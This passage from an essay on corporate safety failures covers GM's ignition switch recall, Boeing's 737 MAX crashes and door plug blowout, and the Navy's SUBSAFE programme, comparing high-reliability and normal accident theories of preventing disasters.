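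The first recall covered about 700,000 vehicles. GM expanded it after criticism in the press, and NHTSA (2014) put the eventual total at 2,190,934 in the United States. Better keys for all these vehicles would have cost under $2.2 million, at less than a dollar each. GM paid the government $900 million in 2015, on top of compensation to victims. The new keys would not have prevented every stall, but GM could have afforded them.

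GM has acknowledged 15 deaths. The compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg counted 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, and IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives the same figures. GM counted only crashes in which the switch may have stopped the airbags from inflating, which excludes the Georgia crash, whereas Feinberg set his own criteria for accepting claims. Because the Ion's recorder stored nothing after the power failed, the true number will probably never be known.

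### Whether GM hid the defect

Valukas concluded that there had been no cover-up. He told Congress he had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they believed concerned safety. *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) reports that he also thought the engineers focused on cost because they misunderstood the danger, although he could not rule out that GM's general cost-cutting played a part.

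This explanation is mostly convincing for the years up to 2011, apart from the missing word in the service bulletin, but not for the period after the spring of 2012. GM admitted to the prosecutors that some of its staff knew, about 20 months before the company told NHTSA, that the switch could disable the airbags. In October 2012 GM staff assured the regulator that the company dealt with safety problems promptly, while keeping this one out of the recall process. Dealers also sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch after GM had certified the cars as safe.

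Federal law had no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late, so prosecutors charged GM with concealing facts from its regulator and with wire fraud. They agreed to defer the case for three years if the company cooperated. They charged no individuals, according to Bloomberg (2015).

### What GM changed

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president and a senior lawyer. It appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, hired 35 more safety investigators and moved recall decisions to a higher level of the company. Barra told Congress that GM now treated a stall caused by a defect as a safety issue. Through a new programme called Speak Up For Safety, GM encouraged employees to report dangers and promised to recognise those who did.

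The best evidence of a change is that GM recalled far more cars. By mid-June 2014 it had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. One involved the 2006 Chevrolet Impala. An employee had warned in October 2005 that its ignition could switch off after a bump in the road, writing that she was "thinking big recall". GM had clearly lowered its threshold for recalls, but it did so under scrutiny from Congress and prosecutors, and clearing a backlog is weak evidence of how the company would treat the next warning.

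The agreement with the prosecutors did not produce a public test either. Under it, an outside monitor could interview GM's staff and inspect its files for three years. But the monitor reviewed only GM's procedures, had no power to judge whether a particular safety decision was right, and reported confidentially to the prosecutors and the company.

Whether employees would speak up was also in doubt. One safety employee had told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to press safety issues because he believed GM had pushed out his predecessor for doing so. In Time, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that Barra had asked staff to go to their supervisors first and to her only if that failed. He thought few would risk their careers that way.

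### An inquiry that the company paid for

Valukas harshly criticized GM's engineers, lawyers and committees, but found that Barra, her predecessors and the board had not known about the switch. Critics questioned his independence. New Economic Perspectives' *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (2014) pointed out that his law firm had long worked for GM, and that one of its lawyers had been GM's general counsel from 2006 to 2009. Valukas later represented GM in its agreement with the prosecutors.

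The Center for Auto Safety (2014) told Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence, and that it left out documents showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. It also complained that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 choice of a short plunger over a longer, safer one. Some of the gaps were outside his control, because he had no access to employees of Delphi, the supplier, and saw only some of its records (WBOI, 2014).

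The prosecutors' later account largely confirmed his sequence of events, so being paid by the company does not seem to have led him to distort the basic facts. It is harder to be confident about his treatment of the leadership. Barra had run global product development since 2011, and an executive who joined the search for a solution in 2012 reported to her for part of that time. She testified that he never told her about the switch. Diana DeGette, a member of the House committee, accepted that senior executives might not have known, but said that this was alarming and did not excuse them.

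## Boeing's 737 MAX, from the 2018 crash to the 2024 door plug failure

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, both after software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Aircraft makers are supervised more closely than carmakers, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must approve a design before airlines can fly it. The FAA had approved the MAX in March 2017.

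Much of the public evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, often in a prosecutorial tone, and Boeing disputed their reading of some documents.

### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320. One analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion to develop, while putting new engines on the 737 would cost about $3 billion. But the 737, a 1960s design, sat close to the ground. The new engines were too big for the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, engine thrust could now push it up further and risk a stall, in which the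 wings lose lift.

Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight.

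The first version of MCAS was weaker and harder to trigger than the final one. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker reported in the Seattle Times in 2019 that Boeing designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It acted only if g-forces were also high, and it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a low-speed stall. In March 2016 the programme's two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed too. Boeing dropped the g-force condition because g-forces are small at low speed, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect in slow air. Each change had an engineering reason, but together they made a much stronger system depend on a single sensor.

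When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

### Pilots as the back-up

Aviation rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe. Boeing could justify relying on one sensor only if it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it in time, which made the failure seem less serious in the safety assessment. Pilots could correct it by using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds.

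Boeing had evidence against this assumption by November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a flight simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. One slow response does not prove that most pilots would be slow, but a test pilot is usually better prepared than an airline crew, so Boeing had good reason to test ordinary pilots on the same failure.

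Real crews also had to deal with other alerts, because a false angle-of-attack reading could make the control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The fault that triggered MCAS therefore distracted the pilots who were supposed to stop it. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not tested this combination in a simulator before certification.

Simulator training might have prepared pilots for such a failure, but Boeing was determined to keep the FAA from requiring it. Teal said that avoiding the requirement "was a design objective". Airlines wanted pilots who flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the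 requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

This objective affected both the aircraft and what Boeing said about it. In 2013 managers rejected a computer-based check on the speed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. That June, employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

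The FAA approved a computer course of about two hours, and most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later told Congress that the company did not want to give pilots more information than was useful. This principle is sensible for a manual, but it does not work for a system whose only backup is the pilot.

Boeing's reasons were more openly financial than those of GM's engineers, but this does not prove that anyone knowingly traded lives for money. Boeing had put a price on simulator training, but the committee's findings include no estimate of the deaths that skipping it might cause. Many of the people involved seem to have believed that MCAS was harmless.

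### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA could have caught these mistakes, but Boeing's own employees did much of the agency's checking. A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of that confirmation to qualified people inside the company, known as authorized representatives, who examine designs and test results and approve them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA is supposed to keep new or especially risky features for its own engineers, review the representatives' work on the rest, and then issue the certificate.

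Before 2005, the FAA appointed representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. It then began to authorise whole companies, so Boeing appointed and managed its own representatives, who numbered about 1,500. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer.

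The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. The people who built a new flight-control system usually know the most about it, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to match their expertise across every aircraft programme. It had used company representatives for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. These representatives also have a formal duty to the regulator, unlike employees at AI developers who test their own company's models. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always dangerous, but it is little evidence that delegation will catch a rare design fault.

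Delegation depends on the FAA knowing which features to review itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An international team of regulators later found that the safety documents for MCAS were among those the FAA had first kept for its own review and then delegated. Boeing has said it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The team agreed that the FAA knew of the software, but found that separate groups had received the details in fragments, so FAA engineers did not see how much MCAS could do.

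Some of Boeing's representatives knew more, as these cases from the committee's investigation show.

| When | What a representative knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of speed trim | The representative agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | The representative asked about it, but Boeing kept the single sensor |
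| 2015–2018 | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond | At least four representatives knew and did not tell the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS had repeatedly worked against a test pilot | Boeing made small adjustments, and the FAA did not hear of the concern |
| 2017 | An alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | The representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020 |

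The 737 MAX was designed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, but told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

The representatives did not necessarily break any rules, since they had no general duty to report their concerns to the FAA. But Boeing controlled their pay and careers, so they were not an independent check, and speaking up could be risky. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's own engineers were independent of Boeing, but their managers sometimes overruled them in Boeing's favour, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables.

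### Between the two crashes

Structural secrecy explains much of what happened before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, since few people seem to have known about all three of the single sensor, the redesign and the test pilot's slow response. It explains much less of what happened after the crash.

The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic had fitted a second-hand sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not how the crew had solved the problem. On flight 610 the next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

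Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November reminding crews how to stop unwanted stabiliser movement, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned the MCAS software, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from the draft directive. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Because the estimate covered decades, it may have made a delay of a few months look tolerable. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, for example, there would be one every two years, or roughly a one-in-four chance of a crash in any six months. The risk would have been lower while the fleet was small, and officials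 expected the bulletin to help. But even a much smaller chance of losing another full airliner was too high to justify waiting.

There were other warnings. Boeing told the FAA that month that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS. The draft, dated 8 February, suggested that the assumptions about pilots' reactions were wrong but found no breach of the rules and no need for corrective action. Meanwhile, Boeing maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manual and proposed that pilots need only read about it. On 1 March, nine days before flight 302 crashed, the FAA replied that this might not be enough.

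Ethiopian investigators found that the crew of flight 302 had cut the power to the stabiliser, as Boeing's bulletin advised, but could not then move it by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US and French accident agencies later said the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes, including leaving the engines at high thrust. Even if the agencies are right, Boeing and the FAA were relying on pilots to perform almost perfectly in an emergency that had already killed one crew.

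This makes the second crash harder to reconcile with the responsibility assumption than the first. Boeing and the FAA had noticed the danger, identified the software and started work on a remedy, as a responsible company and regulator should, but they wrongly decided that the aircraft could fly in the meantime. Boeing's strong commercial interest in avoiding another crash did not improve its judgement.

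China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA, which had said it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane, followed on 13 March. Foreign regulators were independent of Boeing, but they too had let the MAX fly after the first crash. A rule agreed in advance might have worked better. It could have grounded any new model after a fatal crash that a single faulty part might have caused, until the manufacturer had fixed the fault or shown that it did not cause the crash.

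The MAX was grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to use both of the sensors already on the aircraft and to prevent repeated activation, and it recommended simulator training. Even the largest discount to Southwest would have been a small part of what the grounding cost Boeing, so the company could have afforded the remedy.

### Reform and the missing bolts

Boeing had promised to reform before either crash. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open investigations into the company, most of them about failures to fix known problems or stop them from recurring. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. It promised to improve quality control, introduce a formal safety management system, and stop the heads of its representatives' unit from advocating for the company. Three months later its managers approved the MCAS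 redesign.

Another warning came in June 2018 from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing built the 737. He wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson later testified that when he told the manager the armed forces would stop production in such conditions, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production.

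After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act as a representative and made it illegal for companies to interfere with their work. It also ordered a review by outside experts, who in February 2024 reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its representatives' unit to reduce interference, but the experts found that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings, much the same weakness that the 2016 survey had revealed.

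On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9, at about 16,000 feet, a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that workers had removed four bolts during a repair at the factory and never put them back.

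Any one of the bolts could have held the plug in place. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never found out who had refitted it. Boeing's procedures required specialist technicians to open or close a door plug, but none were at work when someone closed this one, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Nobody had properly recorded the job, so no quality inspector knew to check it. The inspection meant to catch workers' mistakes depended on a worker filling in the right record.

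The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA's inspections and audits failed to deal with Boeing's repeated record-keeping problems, according to Flying's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident*. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both organisations (CBS News). She credited Kelly Ortberg, who became Boeing's chief executive in 2024, with many safety improvements, but said more was needed (OPB, 2025).

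The reforms after the crashes did not prevent the blowout, partly because the bolts had nothing to do with MCAS and many of the reforms concerned how the FAA approves designs, not how Boeing builds aircraft. That explanation does not apply to the 2016 settlement, which also covered production. This time, the NTSB's recommendations included a physical safeguard. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the agency asked Boeing to redesign the plug for new aircraft and refit existing ones, improve training, and keep track of the parts that workers remove.

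### The board, the prosecutors and the production limit

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over the two crashes. Delaware law can make directors personally liable if they fail to oversee a company's most important risks. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives but let most of the case against the directors proceed. According to The D&O Diary, the court found that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no proper means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and ignored warning signs afterwards.

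The ruling supports the idea that a board cannot simply rely on managers to report safety problems. The directors settled before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Their insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, so the directors lost very little money despite the threat of personal liability.

The criminal case was not decisive either. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that Boeing improved its compliance programme. Prosecutors charged only one employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury later acquitted him. The door plug blew out two days before the deferral period ended.

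In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the government offered to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety. Boeing would choose its own consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The judge dismissed the case that November, saying he disagreed with the government's decision but had no power to overrule it. Victims' families challenged the dismissal.

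The FAA's response to the blowout affected the factory more directly. The agency limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month and sent in more inspectors. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, shortly after it resumed letting Boeing's representatives issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft. A production limit restrains the company even when its managers wrongly believe they can safely build faster. But the FAA still has to judge when Boeing is ready, and its audits had failed to catch the problems that led to the missing bolts.

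## The US Navy's submarine safety programme

In 1963 the US Navy rewrote its submarine safety rules on the assumption that its own designers, shipyards and inspectors would make mistakes. Under the new programme, called SUBSAFE, a submarine must be certified as able to stay watertight and to surface if water gets in. From the programme's start until 2011, the Navy lost no submarine that held this certificate.

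The Navy created SUBSAFE after USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to a House committee by the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, describes what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited the electrical systems, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

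The Navy had reason to doubt Thresher's silver-brazed joints, about 3,000 of which were exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During her last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints, but Thresher went to sea anyway. If one of those joints sank her, the failure was avoidable, because the Navy could have kept her in the yard and tested the rest.

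According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the investigators also asked why the joints were bad and found poor specifications, poor shipbuilding and maintenance, and missing records of the work done and materials used. They concluded that the Navy's risk management had not kept up with its submarines. The Navy set up SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking and issued its requirements that December.

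### Losses before and after Thresher

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then, Sullivan testified, it had lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy leaves Scorpion out of SUBSAFE's record because the submarine had no SUBSAFE certificate. Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy was under Cold War pressure to keep submarines at sea, and its most senior officer allowed a shorter overhaul and put off the SUBSAFE inspections. As a result, Scorpion never got the redesigned emergency surfacing system. Leveson reports that the most likely cause of the loss was the explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes, which SUBSAFE was not meant to prevent.

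It is fair to exclude Scorpion when judging whether certified submarines are safer from flooding. But Scorpion does count against the Navy as an organisation, because its leaders set the rules aside to save time only four years after the Navy wrote them.

The comparison with the years before 1963 also slightly overstates the improvement, because those years include the early, primitive submarines and the Second World War. Between the end of that war and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including Thresher, or about one every six years. Even at that rate, it would have lost about eight more in the next fifty years. The change is too large to be luck, but some of it may have come from better designs and crews, and there was no similar fleet without SUBSAFE to compare with.

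More direct evidence comes from an accident in 2005, when USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member and injuring others. Its bow was badly damaged, but the submarine did not flood, its emergency surfacing system worked and it returned to port under its own power. Preventing the collision was not part of SUBSAFE's role, but the submarine survived it in the way the programme is designed to ensure.

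### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers only the hull's watertightness and the systems a crew needs to stop flooding and reach the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy applies its strictest rules only to the parts that matter for flooding, which Leveson thinks makes the rules more practical and easier to accept. But a certified submarine can still be in danger from something else, such as a faulty torpedo.

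Within the boundary, the Navy certifies nothing without "objective quality evidence", its term for a statement of fact about a part or a job, based on an observation, measurement or test that someone can verify. For a weld, this would include the worker's signed form and the inspection results. Without that evidence, the Navy will not certify even a good weld. It also does not accept estimates of probability, because people usually cannot verify them. Under a rule like this, Boeing would have needed test results to support its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the result it had was a response time of more than ten seconds.

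The rule also applies to repairs. Before anyone opens a certified system, they must fill in a form that identifies the work and the standard it must meet. The people who authorise the job, do it and check it must all sign the form. This paperwork alone is not enough, because a Navy worker could still skip it, as workers did at Boeing with the door plug.

The Navy divides authority over each submarine among three groups:

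- The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.
- The technical authority sets the standards. It consists of specialists with formal responsibility for a particular subject, who decide whether to allow any exception.
- The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and checks that the other two follow its requirements.

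When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two groups in the room. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official must also discuss dissenting opinions before approving sea trials, and the Navy holds a second review afterwards. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers out of NASA's hearing, which would have been much harder at a meeting like this.

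The three groups are separate but belong to the same naval command. Leveson writes that the arrangement works only because senior leaders support the safety requirements when programme managers complain about delays. So the Navy still relies on responsible senior leaders, as the waiver for Scorpion showed. Some of them also have a personal reason to be careful because, according to Sullivan, many designers and senior managers go to sea on each submarine's trials.

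### Audits and yearly training

Within about twenty years, people in SUBSAFE had become complacent. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole programme, and a year later it made the safety and quality assurance office independent. Auditors found discrepancies, and several certified components broke down. The Challenger disaster in January 1986 made the review more urgent, and a group of senior experts then found complacency "fostered by past success". People had started to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. This is close to what Vaughan called normalisation of deviance, but the Navy noticed it before it led to the loss of a submarine.

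Until then the Navy had audited individual submarines but not the organisations that built and maintained them. Since 1986 it has also audited shipyards, engineering offices and its own headquarters, normally every two years. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths of them from other organisations in the programme, so the auditors know the work and can take ideas back to their own workplaces. People in the programme say "Trust everybody, but check up", and the auditors look for problems rather than for someone to blame.

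Everyone from apprentices to admirals must also take yearly training. They watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. They must then pass an exam, according to *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015), a presentation by the safety office's deputy director. He listed short memories among the programme's main challenges, along with shrinking budgets and fraud.

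### The falsified steel tests

At the time of Schaffer's presentation, a fraud had been going on for thirty years. Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on steel between 1985 and 2017. The foundry, which Bradken bought in 2008, made castings for submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that she falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The castings went to 30 submarines.

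Thomas does not fit the picture of an amoral calculator. Her lawyer said she had not gained financially, and the judge called her actions "a crime of pride and ego". She told investigators that she had passed some of the steel because she thought it was "stupid" of the Navy to require tests at minus 100 °F (minus 73 °C), according to Navy Times' *Navy says it ensured sub safety after faked strength tests surfaced* (2022).

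In May 2017 a lab employee noticed that someone had altered the test cards. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's management had known before then. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested they were not fraud, and later admitted that this had hindered the Navy's investigation.

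SUBSAFE's evidence rule gave little protection here because the evidence existed but was false. A shipbuilder, a Navy inspector and an auditor could each confirm that the steel had a signed certificate with passing figures, but all three relied on the same laboratory, which made this a common-cause failure. The Navy also left a gap in its audits. Schaffer explained that suppliers of new material were exempt from the system of authorised firms and two-yearly audits, on the grounds that the purchasing process ensured that they complied.

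The Navy already knew that a supplier might lie. Schaffer described how someone asked a distributor, Bristol Alloys, and the original mill for the same record and found that the two versions did not match. Investigators then uncovered widespread falsification. Comparing records would not have caught Thomas, because her laboratory produced the original results. A second laboratory could have caught her by testing a few castings itself. If the false results were spread evenly, a random sample of five castings would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one with a false result.

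An inspection adds very little protection when the inspector makes the same honest mistake as the supplier, as happened with one kind of pipe the Navy used. The Navy's standard for the pipe referred to a commercial standard and added further tests. When the commercial standard dropped some of its tests, distributors wrongly concluded that the Navy no longer required them. The Navy's inspectors misread the change in the same way and accepted the pipe, which went into critical parts of submarines.

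No submarine is known to have failed because of Thomas's steel. The Navy spent nearly $14 million checking the parts, work that included 50,000 hours of engineering, and still monitors some of them. James Geurts, then the Navy's head of acquisition, said the Navy believed it had dealt with any risk to submarines in service, according to TWZ's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results*. But the Navy declined to say which submarines had the steel or what it had done to make them safe.

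The submarines evidently had some margin for ordinary use, probably in part because the Navy tested the steel at a temperature far below that of any sea. Their margin in a collision, which the toughness requirement was meant to provide, is less clear. Years of normal service provide little evidence of it, and outsiders cannot check the Navy's analysis.

### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

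SUBSAFE is relevant to a long dispute about dangerous technologies. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did hazardous work with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who summarised their view as the belief that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". They do so by putting safety first, training constantly, learning from near misses, having more than one safeguard and letting the people closest to a danger act on it.

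Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew on this research to advise managers to look for small signs of failure, resist simple explanations, stay close to the daily work, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. SUBSAFE's training and audits fit this advice well, and Schaffer presented the programme as an example of a high-reliability organisation. But *High reliability organizations* points out that the advice gives little attention to having a powerful safety official outside the production side of the organisation, which SUBSAFE has.

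Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises the two conditions he thought made a major accident almost inevitable in the long run. One is complexity, which means that no operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. The other is tight coupling, which means that a process, once started, must finish within a certain time, leaving little chance to intervene. Thresher's last minutes illustrate both. A leak led to an electrical fault and then a loss of power, while a separate fault in the air system took away the crew's other means of surfacing.

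Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found many close calls, which he thought fitted Perrow's theory better. He also doubted that adding safeguards always helps. Perrow later argued for limiting how much any organisation can destroy.

Both sides accept that people make mistakes, but they disagree about whether an organisation can reliably catch those mistakes. The strongest support for high-reliability research would be a comparison showing that, among organisations using the same technology, those with its recommended practices had far fewer serious accidents. Evidence that the practices came before the good record would also help. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had few accidents, which is the reverse of the problem with Turner's inquiries. Their studies would therefore miss an organisation that had the same practices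 and still had a disaster.

The best evidence for normal accident theory would be serious accidents at well-run organisations, in which small faults combined in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Such accidents should also be more common in complex, tightly coupled systems, however good the management. A long period without an accident is only weak evidence against the theory, because Perrow did not say how soon an "inevitable" accident should happen. If losses occurred on average once every 17 years, for example, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of fifty years without one.

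One of Schaffer's cases is the kind of failure Perrow had in mind. A supplier of a nickel-copper alloy stopped adding extra aluminium at the start of melting, because workers would cut off the affected end of the ingot anyway. The change left more weak metal at that end, but nobody told them to cut off more. The chemical sample came from too far along the ingot to reveal the problem, and the supplier's ideal heat treatment hid the weakness. The metal fell short of the required strength only when other manufacturers heated it again under less favourable conditions. Each step was understandable, but together they put weak metal into critical parts of submarines.

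No submarine sank because of the alloy, so high-reliability researchers could point to it as an error that the organisation caught. The steel fraud is harder for them to explain, because it lasted 32 years and no audit found it. SUBSAFE is good evidence that disciplined organisation can make one well-understood danger rare, but weaker evidence that the same methods would work for a danger that people have not yet defined. Part of its success also came from changes to the submarines that Perrow might have approved of. After Thresher, the Navy fitted levers that let the crew shut off flooding pipes from a central panel, so that a leak was less likely to cause other failures.

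### What a company would find hard to copy

Leveson argues that most of SUBSAFE could work in private industry. About 40,000 people take part in the programme, many of them employees of private contractors, and they meet its requirements. A company could require evidence for each safety claim, give several people the power to stop a release, and invite outside experts to audit its work.

Contractors follow the SUBSAFE rules because the Navy, their customer, demands it. The Navy writes the rules into its contracts, sends inspectors to the shipyards and can refuse to accept a submarine. It also has a direct interest in safety because its own sailors live aboard. Ford's customers could not inspect the Pinto's crash tests, and most people who flew on the 737 MAX had never heard of MCAS. A company that sells to the public has no customer with the Navy's knowledge and power, so a regulator would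 have to impose and enforce the safety rules.

The Navy also faces less commercial pressure. It can be short of money and behind schedule, and Sullivan told Congress he was worried about having enough engineers to supervise the work. But it does not lose sales to a rival when it keeps a submarine in the yard. If a company split authority among three groups as the Navy does, all of them would still answer to a chief executive whose income depends on selling the product.

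SUBSAFE also benefits from a stable product and a clear definition of failure. The Navy builds a few classes of submarine over many years, and everybody agrees that a submarine must keep water out. When the Navy began to use computers to steer submarines, it wrote separate safety requirements for those systems and issued them in 2004. A company whose product changes every few months would have to keep revising which parts it treats as critical to safety, often before anyone knew how the new version could fail.

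## What trials and statistics show about company self-regulation

Inquiries study only failures, so the histories of Ford, General Motors and Boeing cannot show how often companies deal with a danger properly. Studies that compare hundreds of companies give a better idea. In the most reliable ones, companies are chosen at random to face a new rule, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the rule. Other studies follow companies that decided whether to join a safety programme, so researchers have to work out whether the programme made its members safer or attracted a certain kind of company.

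### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

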